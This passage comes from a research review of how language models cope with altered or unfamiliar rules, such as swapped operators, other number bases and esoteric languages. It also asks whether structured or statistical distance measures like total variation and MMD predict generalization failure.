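
| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
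| GPT-4o-mini, working step by step | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

QwQ, an open reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), could use an unfamiliar rulebook, but not one that contradicted the usual meanings. Its score with swapped meanings also depended on the notation, rising from 7% to 71% when the researchers wrote the rules in another standard format. Most of the models had matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in a comprehension check.

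For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap had almost closed on these short programs. But on computer-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, the model scored 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped symbols. Most of the drop with swapped symbols also occurred with new ones, so the old meanings seem to explain only a small part of it.

The models might have failed because predicting every value takes many steps. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore asked models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke (*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, 2026). With multiplication and division swapped, for example, 5 * 0 is an error and 5 / 0 is not. The models still did especially badly when meanings changed. The study covered only open models, so it doesn't show how the best commercial models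 would do.

In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026), three leading models had similar trouble with redefined logic operators. They kept reverting to the standard meanings, but the test had only 30 questions, all designed as traps. Small models trained by reinforcement learning also struggle with altered rules in mathematics. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), accuracy dropped from 75% to 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64% to 36% for a 3-billion-parameter one. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) uses a similar test, with rules such as doing addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14.

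There is less evidence on invented formal systems. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026), GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting found proofs for only about 23% of the logic problems when it had to build them from a few basic axioms. But the theorems belonged to ordinary logic, and the study didn't compare results under an altered set of axioms, so it shows that such proofs are hard, not that unfamiliar rules make them so.

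### How much do tools explain?

Language models make errors in long calculations even under the usual rules. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits in base 10 and giving only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. A fair test of altered arithmetic therefore has to compare the usual and altered rules on numbers of the same length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) does this for bases 7 and 10, with numbers of 1 to 10 digits.

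A model can also avoid applying an altered rule by translating the problem into a familiar one. In sample answers from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), the model adds 66 and 50 in base 7 by converting them to 48 and 35, adding these in base 10 to get 83, and converting the result back to 146, which is correct. A high score in an unusual base may therefore show skill at conversion rather than a method of adding that works in any base.

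Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs, use the same trick on a larger scale. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, which are rarely used for practical work. One is Brainfuck, in which a program moves a pointer between memory cells. Top models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript but only 0–11% in the esoteric languages.

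A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the problems in four of these languages and let them test their programs before submitting them. GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting solved 99.7% on average and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11%.

On Brainfuck, the two best agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 problems to solving 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. The agents could still run and test their code, so the drop shows how much they relied on a familiar language rather than on tools in general. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code.

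Advice to use this strategy barely helped weaker agents. With ready-made Python helper code that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. The hard part for Sonnet was evidently building the translator rather than following the idea.

These languages test rare rules more than altered ones, so they resemble the new symbols in Thimmaiah and colleagues' experiment more than the swapped operators. Tools also can't fully explain the progress, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the results of short programs with swapped operators without running them.

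### The shape of the decline

Few studies alter a rule in graded steps, and those that do show no single pattern. GPT-4's scores in different number bases didn't fall steadily with distance from base 10. Base 9 was the hardest, even though it is only one step away. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher scores in bases 8 and 16 to those bases being more common in the training data.

Accuracy came closer to a steady decline in Wu and colleagues' guitar task. GPT-4 had to say where to place the fingers for a chord when one or two strings were retuned. Its accuracy was 48% with standard tuning, 23% with a popular alternative and between 2% and 18% with four rarer ones. They report that, apart from the popular tuning, accuracy generally fell with distance from the standard. But raising one string by a semitone reduced accuracy to 12%, while raising another by two semitones reduced it only to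 18%.

A gradual decline in average score can also be misleading, because a model that never follows the new rule can produce one. Swapping e and m in the alphabet changes only four of the 25 pairs of neighbouring letters, while reordering 20 letters changes nearly all of them. If the puzzles draw evenly on the whole alphabet, a model that ignores the new order will still get many answers right after the swap and very few after the larger change. To rule this out, researchers would have to separately score the questions whose answers the change affects.

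Accuracy can also fall when the rules stay the same and only the amount of work grows. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four sets of values made a logical formula true. As the formulas' maximum nesting depth rose from 4 to 8 to 12, o1's accuracy fell from 100% to 73% to 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Small errors build up over many steps, as occasional illegal moves do over a chess game.

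This might explain why altered rules hurt performance more in long programs, but the number of steps doesn't fully explain it. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested programs that another model had translated from C++. These ran for a median of 180 steps, almost as many as the 190 for the computer-generated programs. But with swapped operators, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on the translated programs and only 39% on the generated ones. The generated programs had over seven times as many lines and more deeply nested conditions and loops, which may have made the variables harder to track.

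### From small models to large ones

Small models trained from scratch are useful because the experimenter knows all of their training data. Todd and colleagues' experiments, for example, show that a Transformer can learn to work out an unfamiliar operation from examples, but not how often a large model will do so. The letters in those experiments had no fixed meaning, so the model had no old meaning to override. The results are therefore more relevant to new symbols than to swapped operators, which gave several large models the most trouble.

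Failures in small models are also hard to generalize to large ones. Small Transformers that answer directly often fail on longer sums or parity problems, but a large model may be able to write out the steps, translate the problem or run code. The small models' results are a better guide to what a large model can do without such help. Even then, a similar failure may have a different cause, because large models differ from small ones in size, training data and how they split text into units. The same caution applies to experiments that train small models on synthetic step-by-step reasoning.

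The case for carry-over is stronger when researchers find the same mechanism in both. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines how language models trained on ordinary text represent numbers, including patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. To test whether base 10 was responsible for these patterns, the researchers trained models only on addition, using different bases. The base-10 model encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while the base-15 model encoded remainders for 3, 5 and 15. They found no such signals in the base-16 model. How a network represents numbers can therefore depend on the base it learned, which would give it less to reuse in another base.

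Unlike networks trained only on operation tables, large models also link symbols to everyday situations. In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on sums that gave the arithmetic operators new meanings. The models then applied the new rules to word problems, and the more capable ones generally did so more reliably. This suggests that they use some of the same mechanisms for written sums and word problems. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the result doesn't show that a model will follow a new rule that appears only in its prompt.

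## Does structured distance predict failure better than statistical shift measures?

Nobody seems to have tested structured distance and statistical shift measures on the same models across a graded family of tasks, so the question has no direct answer yet. Small examples show that the two can rank the same tasks in opposite orders. Which one predicts failure better depends on whether the model can work out the new rule from examples. Several related experiments favour measures based on how a task is built, but researchers sometimes chose or fitted the measure after seeing the failures.

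### Measures computed from data

Total variation is half the summed difference between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, summed over all possible examples z.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no example can come from both. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event.

Total variation treats any two different examples as equally different. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead uses a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two examples:

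MMD²(P, Q) = E k(z, z′) + E k(w, w′) − 2 E k(z, w).

Here E means the average, z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ are independent draws from Q. The result is large when examples resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble examples from the other one. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) describes characteristic kernels, for which MMD is 0 only if P and Q are identical. In practice, MMD can still miss a harmful change. *OoD-Bench* (2021) found it insensitive to changes in the link between colour and label in a set of coloured digits.

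Neither formula mentions a model's errors. A bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues does:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source S is the training task and the target T is the new one. The divergence d depends on how well a chosen class of classifiers can tell the two sets of inputs apart, an idea that *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) traces to work from 2006. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, the smallest total error that any single model in the class can achieve on both tasks.

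The bound is most useful under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer to each input doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with concept shift, where the rule linking inputs to answers changes. Replacing addition modulo 5 with subtraction is pure concept shift, because the questions stay the same. This means d is 0, and a perfect adder has a source error of 0, so λ is the only nonzero term. The two operations give different answers to 20 of the 25 questions, and no single model can be right on both tasks for those, so λ is 0.8. The bound correctly allows an error of up to 80%, but calculating λ requires knowing the answers to the new task.

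### Measures computed from rules

Structured distances come in several forms:

- Axioms dropped: the number of properties on a fixed list that the original task has and the new one lacks.
- Share of cases that break an axiom: for associativity on n elements, the number of triples with (x ∘ y) ∘ z ≠ x ∘ (y ∘ z), divided by n³.
- Rule edits: the smallest number of changes that turn one written rule into the other.
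- Program length: K(new | old), the length of the shortest program that computes the new rule when given the old one.

The number of edits depends on the notation. Turning x + y into x − y replaces one symbol, while turning it into x + y + 1 adds two. Program length also depends on the programming language, although length measured in a language matched to Transformers predicted their failures on formal languages well.

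### Opposite rankings modulo 5

Suppose a model has learned addition modulo 5 and each of the 25 pairs of numbers is equally likely. An example is a pair and its answer. The next table compares addition with five other operations. The last column counts how many of three properties (associativity, a two-sided identity and unique division) each operation lacks.

| Operation | Total variation from addition | Triples that break associativity | Properties lost |
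|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, except that 4 + 4 = 0 | 0.04 | 9.6% | 2 |
| The five-element loop described earlier | 0.32 | 41% | 1 |
| The larger of the two numbers | 0.64 | 0% | 1 |
| Subtraction | 0.80 | 80% | 2 |
| x + y + 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

Subtraction agrees with addition on the five pairs whose second number is 0. The operation x + y + 1 agrees with addition on none, and its identity is 4 instead of 0, but renaming every number x as x + 1 turns it into ordinary addition. Subtraction is closer to addition than x + y + 1 is when distance is measured by total variation, but x + y + 1 is closer when distance is measured by associativity or by the number of properties lost.

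If a model keeps adding no matter what the new rule is, total variation predicts its error exactly, because in this setting total variation equals the share of questions whose answers changed. A structured measure therefore can't predict this model's error any better.

A structured distance becomes relevant when the model can relearn the operation from examples, as Todd and colleagues' model could. With their changing letters, addition and x + y + 1 produce the same distribution of prompts, so the total variation between whole prompts is 0. The two rankings therefore conflict partly because the data distance is computed on single facts, while this kind of model responds to whole lists of facts.

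Comparing whole prompts creates another problem. If every prompt contains the full table, no relabelled addition table matches a table for any of the other four operations. Total variation is then 1 for all four, even for the table with a single altered entry, whereas a structured distance can still distinguish them. *DC4L* (2023), which measures the distance between clean and corrupted images, warns that total variation and some related measures saturate in this way when two distributions have no examples in common.

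A compromise is to relabel addition in whichever way best matches the new table, then count the entries that still differ. This gives a distance of 0 for x + y + 1. For subtraction, the best relabelling swaps 2 and 3 and leaves 16 of the 25 entries different, a distance of 0.64. This measure might suit a model that infers labels from examples but always predicts a group table. No one seems to have tested this.

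MMD can rank either subtraction or x + y + 1 as the larger shift, depending on the kernel. If two examples count as similar only when they are identical, MMD² is 0.064 for subtraction and 0.080 for x + y + 1. A second kernel also gives two examples with the same question a similarity of ½ when their answers are neighbours modulo 5, as 4 and 0 are. MMD² then becomes 0.048 for subtraction and 0.040 for x + y + 1, because x + y + 1 always differs from the old answer by one. This kernel builds some knowledge of modular arithmetic into a statistical measure, so structured and statistical distances aren't sharply separate.

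### The trouble with counting axioms

Counting dropped axioms is a poor measure because an axiom counts as lost whether it fails once or almost always. Changing only the answer to 4 + 4 makes addition lose two of the three properties, as many as switching to subtraction does. But this change leaves 24 of the 25 answers the same, and associativity fails for 12 triples, compared with 100 for subtraction.

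The number of properties lost also depends on which properties are listed. The loop and the larger-number operation each lose one of the three properties. If the list also includes commutativity and two-sided inverses, the loop loses three and the larger-number operation loses two. Both lists are reasonable descriptions of the same group, and some of their properties are logically linked, so one change in a table can count as several losses.

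Even with an agreed list of axioms, counting how many are dropped gives each one the same weight, whatever strategy the model uses. Todd and colleagues' model did far better on semigroups than on quasigroups, though both drop two of the three properties. The count also stays at zero when a change breaks no rules, as with the chess boards crowded with knights and rooks.

The share of triples that violate associativity is a better graded measure, but it covers only one axiom. It is 0% both for x + y + 1, which is addition relabelled, and for max(x, y), which has no inverses. Combining several such shares into one distance requires weights, which the algebra doesn't determine.

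### Distance in a chain-of-thought experiment

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit attempt to explain failures by distance. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they argue that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works only near the training data. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question gives a string and a sequence of operations, usually two, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

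Zhao and colleagues define the distance between training and test data as total variation and derive this bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · TV + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible loss on one question, n is the number of training examples, and the bound is supposed to hold with probability 1 − δ. If B is 1, the bound is uninformative once total variation reaches ½. For losses between 0 and B, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and without it the shift term would match the error of the fixed adder exactly. The last term has a more serious problem, because the proof treats the model as if the researchers had fixed it before drawing the training examples.

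Total variation can't rank their altered tasks anyway. Each altered question names a sequence of operations that never occurred in training, so the distance is always 1. Zhao and colleagues rank the tasks with a different score:

T = α × (letters new to their position) + β × (new operations) + γ × (1 if the combination is new).

Although they present their account as a matter of data distribution, this score is a structured distance, because it counts new parts of the task. These were the results for new operations and combinations:

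| Test | Score | Exact matches | Normalized edit distance from the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Familiar operations, new combination | γ | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One new operation | β + γ | 0% | 0.17 |
| A new operation used twice | 2β + γ | 0% | 0.30 |

The number of edits needed to correct the output rises with the score across four conditions, which is mild evidence that the score predicts failure. Exact matches had already collapsed at the first change, so they can't show whether a higher score means more failures. Zhao and colleagues also give a proof that success falls exponentially once the score passes a positive threshold. But the proof assumes the exponential fall from the start, because it has each new part multiply the chance of success by a fixed factor. The threshold in the proof is ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar tasks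 and κ is positive. Since π₀ can't exceed 1, that threshold is never positive.

Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other got 100% of the answers right and 0% of the intermediate steps. The operations commute, so following the trained order still led to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues then paired the rotation with string reversal, which doesn't commute with it, and accuracy on the answers was 0%. Total variation is 1 and the score is γ in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes 100% accuracy on the answers from 0%.

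The share of changed answers does separate them, as it did for the fixed adder. It also accounts for the 0.01% in the table. If a model asked to use one operation twice substitutes the other operation the second time, it will be right only for strings such as ANAN. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%. This calculation requires a guess about which old procedure the model will use, and neither kind of distance provides that guess.

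On length, models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Zhao and colleagues propose that the error at length L follows the formula

ε(L) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀)(1 − exp(−(L − L₀)² / 2σ²)),

where L₀ is the training length, ε₀ is the error at that length, and σ is a number fitted to the results. They then define the length distance as a function of ε(L) − ε₀, the extra error.

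The paper's format distance is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the test prompt's vector and that of any training prompt. The experiment varied the amount of noise in the prompt rather than this distance. With 5% noise, exact matches fell from 100% to 32% for a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. Both models faced the same change, so distance between tasks can't by itself explain the difference between their results. Noise that replaces a letter may also lower the highest achievable accuracy, since no solver can recover the original letter.

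A little fine-tuning fixed many of the failures. The models generally learned a new kind of question quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A task's distance is therefore a poor predictor of how much training the models would need to learn it.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the study, but *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) covers the same subject.

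### Generalizing from a few combined tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained their models on at most three combinations at a time in these tests, so little in the training data pushed the models to treat the operations as separate parts. Training on more combinations can lead to a very different outcome. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, study tasks made of T steps with D options at each step, or Dᵀ tasks in total. They prove that, given enough examples, an ideal learner needs only about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks to handle nearly any of the rest.

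Every option has to appear at least once at every step. After n random tasks, the chance that a particular option has never appeared at a particular step is at most e^(−n/D). With n = D ln(100DT), this bound is 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of option and step, so the chance that any pair is missing is at most 1%.

One test of the theory used parity tasks. Each task has a hidden set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd. A Transformer had to infer the hidden positions from solved examples. When it wrote out its steps, training on about 122 tasks with 15-digit strings was enough for over 95% accuracy on unseen tasks. This was true with three hidden positions and with seven, for which there are 6,435 possible tasks. On a simpler version without written steps, accuracy stayed only slightly above chance.

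Abedsoltan and colleagues then left out tasks deliberately, using ten-digit strings with three hidden positions:

| Tasks left out of training | Accuracy on those tasks |
|---|---|
| Positions 4 and 6 both hidden | 96.2% |
| Position 5 is the second hidden position | 45.6% |

Guessing scores 50%. In both cases, the test tasks had zero probability in training, so the total variation between training and test tasks is 1 and can't explain why only one failed. The amount of training doesn't explain the failure either, because the second experiment still left 100 of the 120 tasks for training, and the formula requires only about 80 if they are chosen at random. In the second experiment, position 5 had never appeared as the second hidden position, whereas in the first, positions 4 and 6 had both appeared in every place they would be needed, but never together. A structured measure that checks whether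 each part has appeared in its place predicts this result, and a count of unfamiliar combinations doesn't.

### Regression outside the trained range

The distance between rules is easy to measure when the rules are lists of numbers. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave Transformers prompts with up to 50 examples of y = w · x, where x is a list of ten numbers and w is a vector of ten hidden weights. Each weight vector had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two points measured how far apart the rules were. They trained 12 models, each on all directions within a maximum angle of a fixed direction, and varied that maximum from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then measured the error in bands 5° wide across the sphere.

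Models trained on a range narrower than about 120° did well inside it and worse outside. With training ranges wider than about 120°, the error was low and roughly the same at every angle. Adding noise to the answers moved the transition to about 135°. The angle between rules was a useful predictor for narrowly trained models but irrelevant for widely trained ones. Total variation would not distinguish the two groups, because it is 1 for any band outside the training range.

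A theoretical bound in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) has a similar limitation. The bound is the ordinary test error multiplied by the largest ratio of a task's test density to its training density. If the training range has a hard edge, the ratio is infinite for tasks beyond it and the bound is uninformative, although Goddard and colleagues' models trained on a wide range of tasks succeeded there. The ratio is more useful when the training density falls off gradually. The paper found that error grew as the test task moved away from the most common training tasks, and grew more slowly when the training distribution had heavier tails.

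The success of the widely trained models also shows that they hadn't learned to restrict their answers to the training range. A solver limited to weights within 120° would answer a task at 175° with weights 55° off. Its mean squared error would be about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering 0. The Transformers' error was much lower than 0.85.

But these models had trained on most of the space. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a point covers about 94% of the sphere, while the region within 45° covers less than 1%. Perhaps more surprisingly, models trained on 45° or more did somewhat better outside their range than the solver confined to that range. The number of training tasks also mattered. Among 480 further models, trained on 4 to 2,048 distinct tasks, some with few tasks fitted their training data but failed even on new tasks inside the range.

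### Two divergences on the same datasets

Research on language comes closest to comparing the two kinds of distance directly. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) describes a question by its atoms, which are basic elements such as words, and its compounds, which are the ways a grammar combines them. Atom divergence compares how often each atom occurs in training and test data, and compound divergence does the same for compounds. Both are statistical measures, but compound divergence also reflects structure because computing it requires knowing the grammar.

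That study kept the atoms similar and varied the compounds. Accuracy fell as compound divergence rose for every type of network it tested. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the accuracy of a Transformer with about 100,000 training examples fell from over 98% at a divergence of 0 to under 20% at 0.7. Compound divergence did not fully predict difficulty, since length made one test harder than its divergence suggested.

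*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) found the opposite relationship. It calculated both divergences for three groups of datasets and correlated them with a Transformer's accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that accuracy rises in a straight line as the divergence grows:

| Group | Correlation with atom divergence | Correlation with compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
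| 24 datasets | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 20 datasets | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 30 datasets | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Models did better when the training and test data were further apart, by either compound or atom divergence, so both measures would predict failure in the wrong direction. The paper's explanation is that higher compound divergence sometimes means the test demands more generalization, and sometimes means the training data gives broader support for the test cases. Using the grammar gave compound divergence at most a small advantage over atom divergence. However, the comparison covers only changes in which words and phrases appear, not the removal of a rule.

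*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) holds out subtasks, then whole tasks, then whole categories. It reports that the similarity between the abilities required at each level and those in training falls from 0.74 to 0.51 to 0.29. Adding a statistical distance for the same three levels could allow a cleaner comparison of the two kinds of measure, though three data points are too few to settle much.

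### Predicting from the network or from causes

Some predictors measure the trained network instead of the tasks. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied how image classifiers arrange pictures of the same class in their internal activity. They trained networks on ten classes and tested how well a simple classifier could use the networks' features to recognize new classes. Networks did worse on new classes when each class varied along fewer useful directions, even among networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes.

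They applied this finding to 20 public network designs, each available in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. For 14 designs, the geometric measures clearly favored one version. Across nine new datasets, that choice was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The paper contrasts this with 37% for choosing the more accurate version, a figure that matches 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20 designs. Always choosing the older version, a tougher baseline, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), and geometry's advantage over it comes entirely from one design. For blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar classes, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

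*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) compares circuits, the small sets of connected components that a network uses to recognize each class. Its score is high when a network uses similar circuits for the same class across image styles and different circuits for different classes. Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unseen style. Three measures that compare the networks' activity without tracing circuits reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. This is good evidence that structure inside a network can help predict how well it generalizes. But the score was used to rank different networks under the same shift, while a distance between tasks has to rank different shifts for the same network.

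Behnam and Wang define a distance on the causes behind the data. It is the largest change in any causal mechanism between two environments:

d(e, e′) = sup_S ‖K_S(e) − K_S(e′)‖,

where K_S(e) describes how setting the variables in S affects the others in environment e. In their bound, the test error is at most the worst training error, plus a constant times this distance, plus an estimation error. Their main experiments test a learning method rather than whether the distance predicts failure. It might also be too coarse for small algebras. If the norm measures the worst case over all inputs, changing only 4 + 4 is as large a change as replacing addition with subtraction.

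### Choosing the distance after the failures

A distance can't explain a failure if it is defined in terms of that failure. Zhao and colleagues' length distance is the clearest case, because it is a function of the extra error it is supposed to explain. The circuit score has a milder version of this problem. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking approaches the true one, but the proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy on new data also have higher scores, and they check this assumption on the same 48 networks.

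A test can also become circular when researchers choose among several measures. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) tried several distances between training and test data and used the Hellinger distance because it correlated best with the observed drop in performance. This is a sensible way to describe one dataset, but the correlation no longer counts as a successful prediction because it was used to choose the distance.

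With only a few tasks, a search of this kind will often succeed by luck. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, so an unrelated measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly. With 17 such measures, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one ranks the tasks perfectly is over 50%.

Structured distances are especially vulnerable to choices made after seeing the results, because researchers must choose the axioms, the weights and the notation. For example, Zhao and colleagues' task score tracks where each letter appears but not where each operation appears. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' parity tasks, if the hidden positions count as letters, the score correctly ranks the tasks with position 5 in second place as harder than those with the new pair. If they count as operations, both sets of tasks get the same score. Either reading is defensible, so a researcher who has seen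 the results could pick the one that fits them. Statistical measures leave choices open too, as the two kernels for subtraction and x + y + 1 show. A fair test of either kind of measure requires researchers to fix every such choice before they measure the model's accuracy on the tasks they want to predict.
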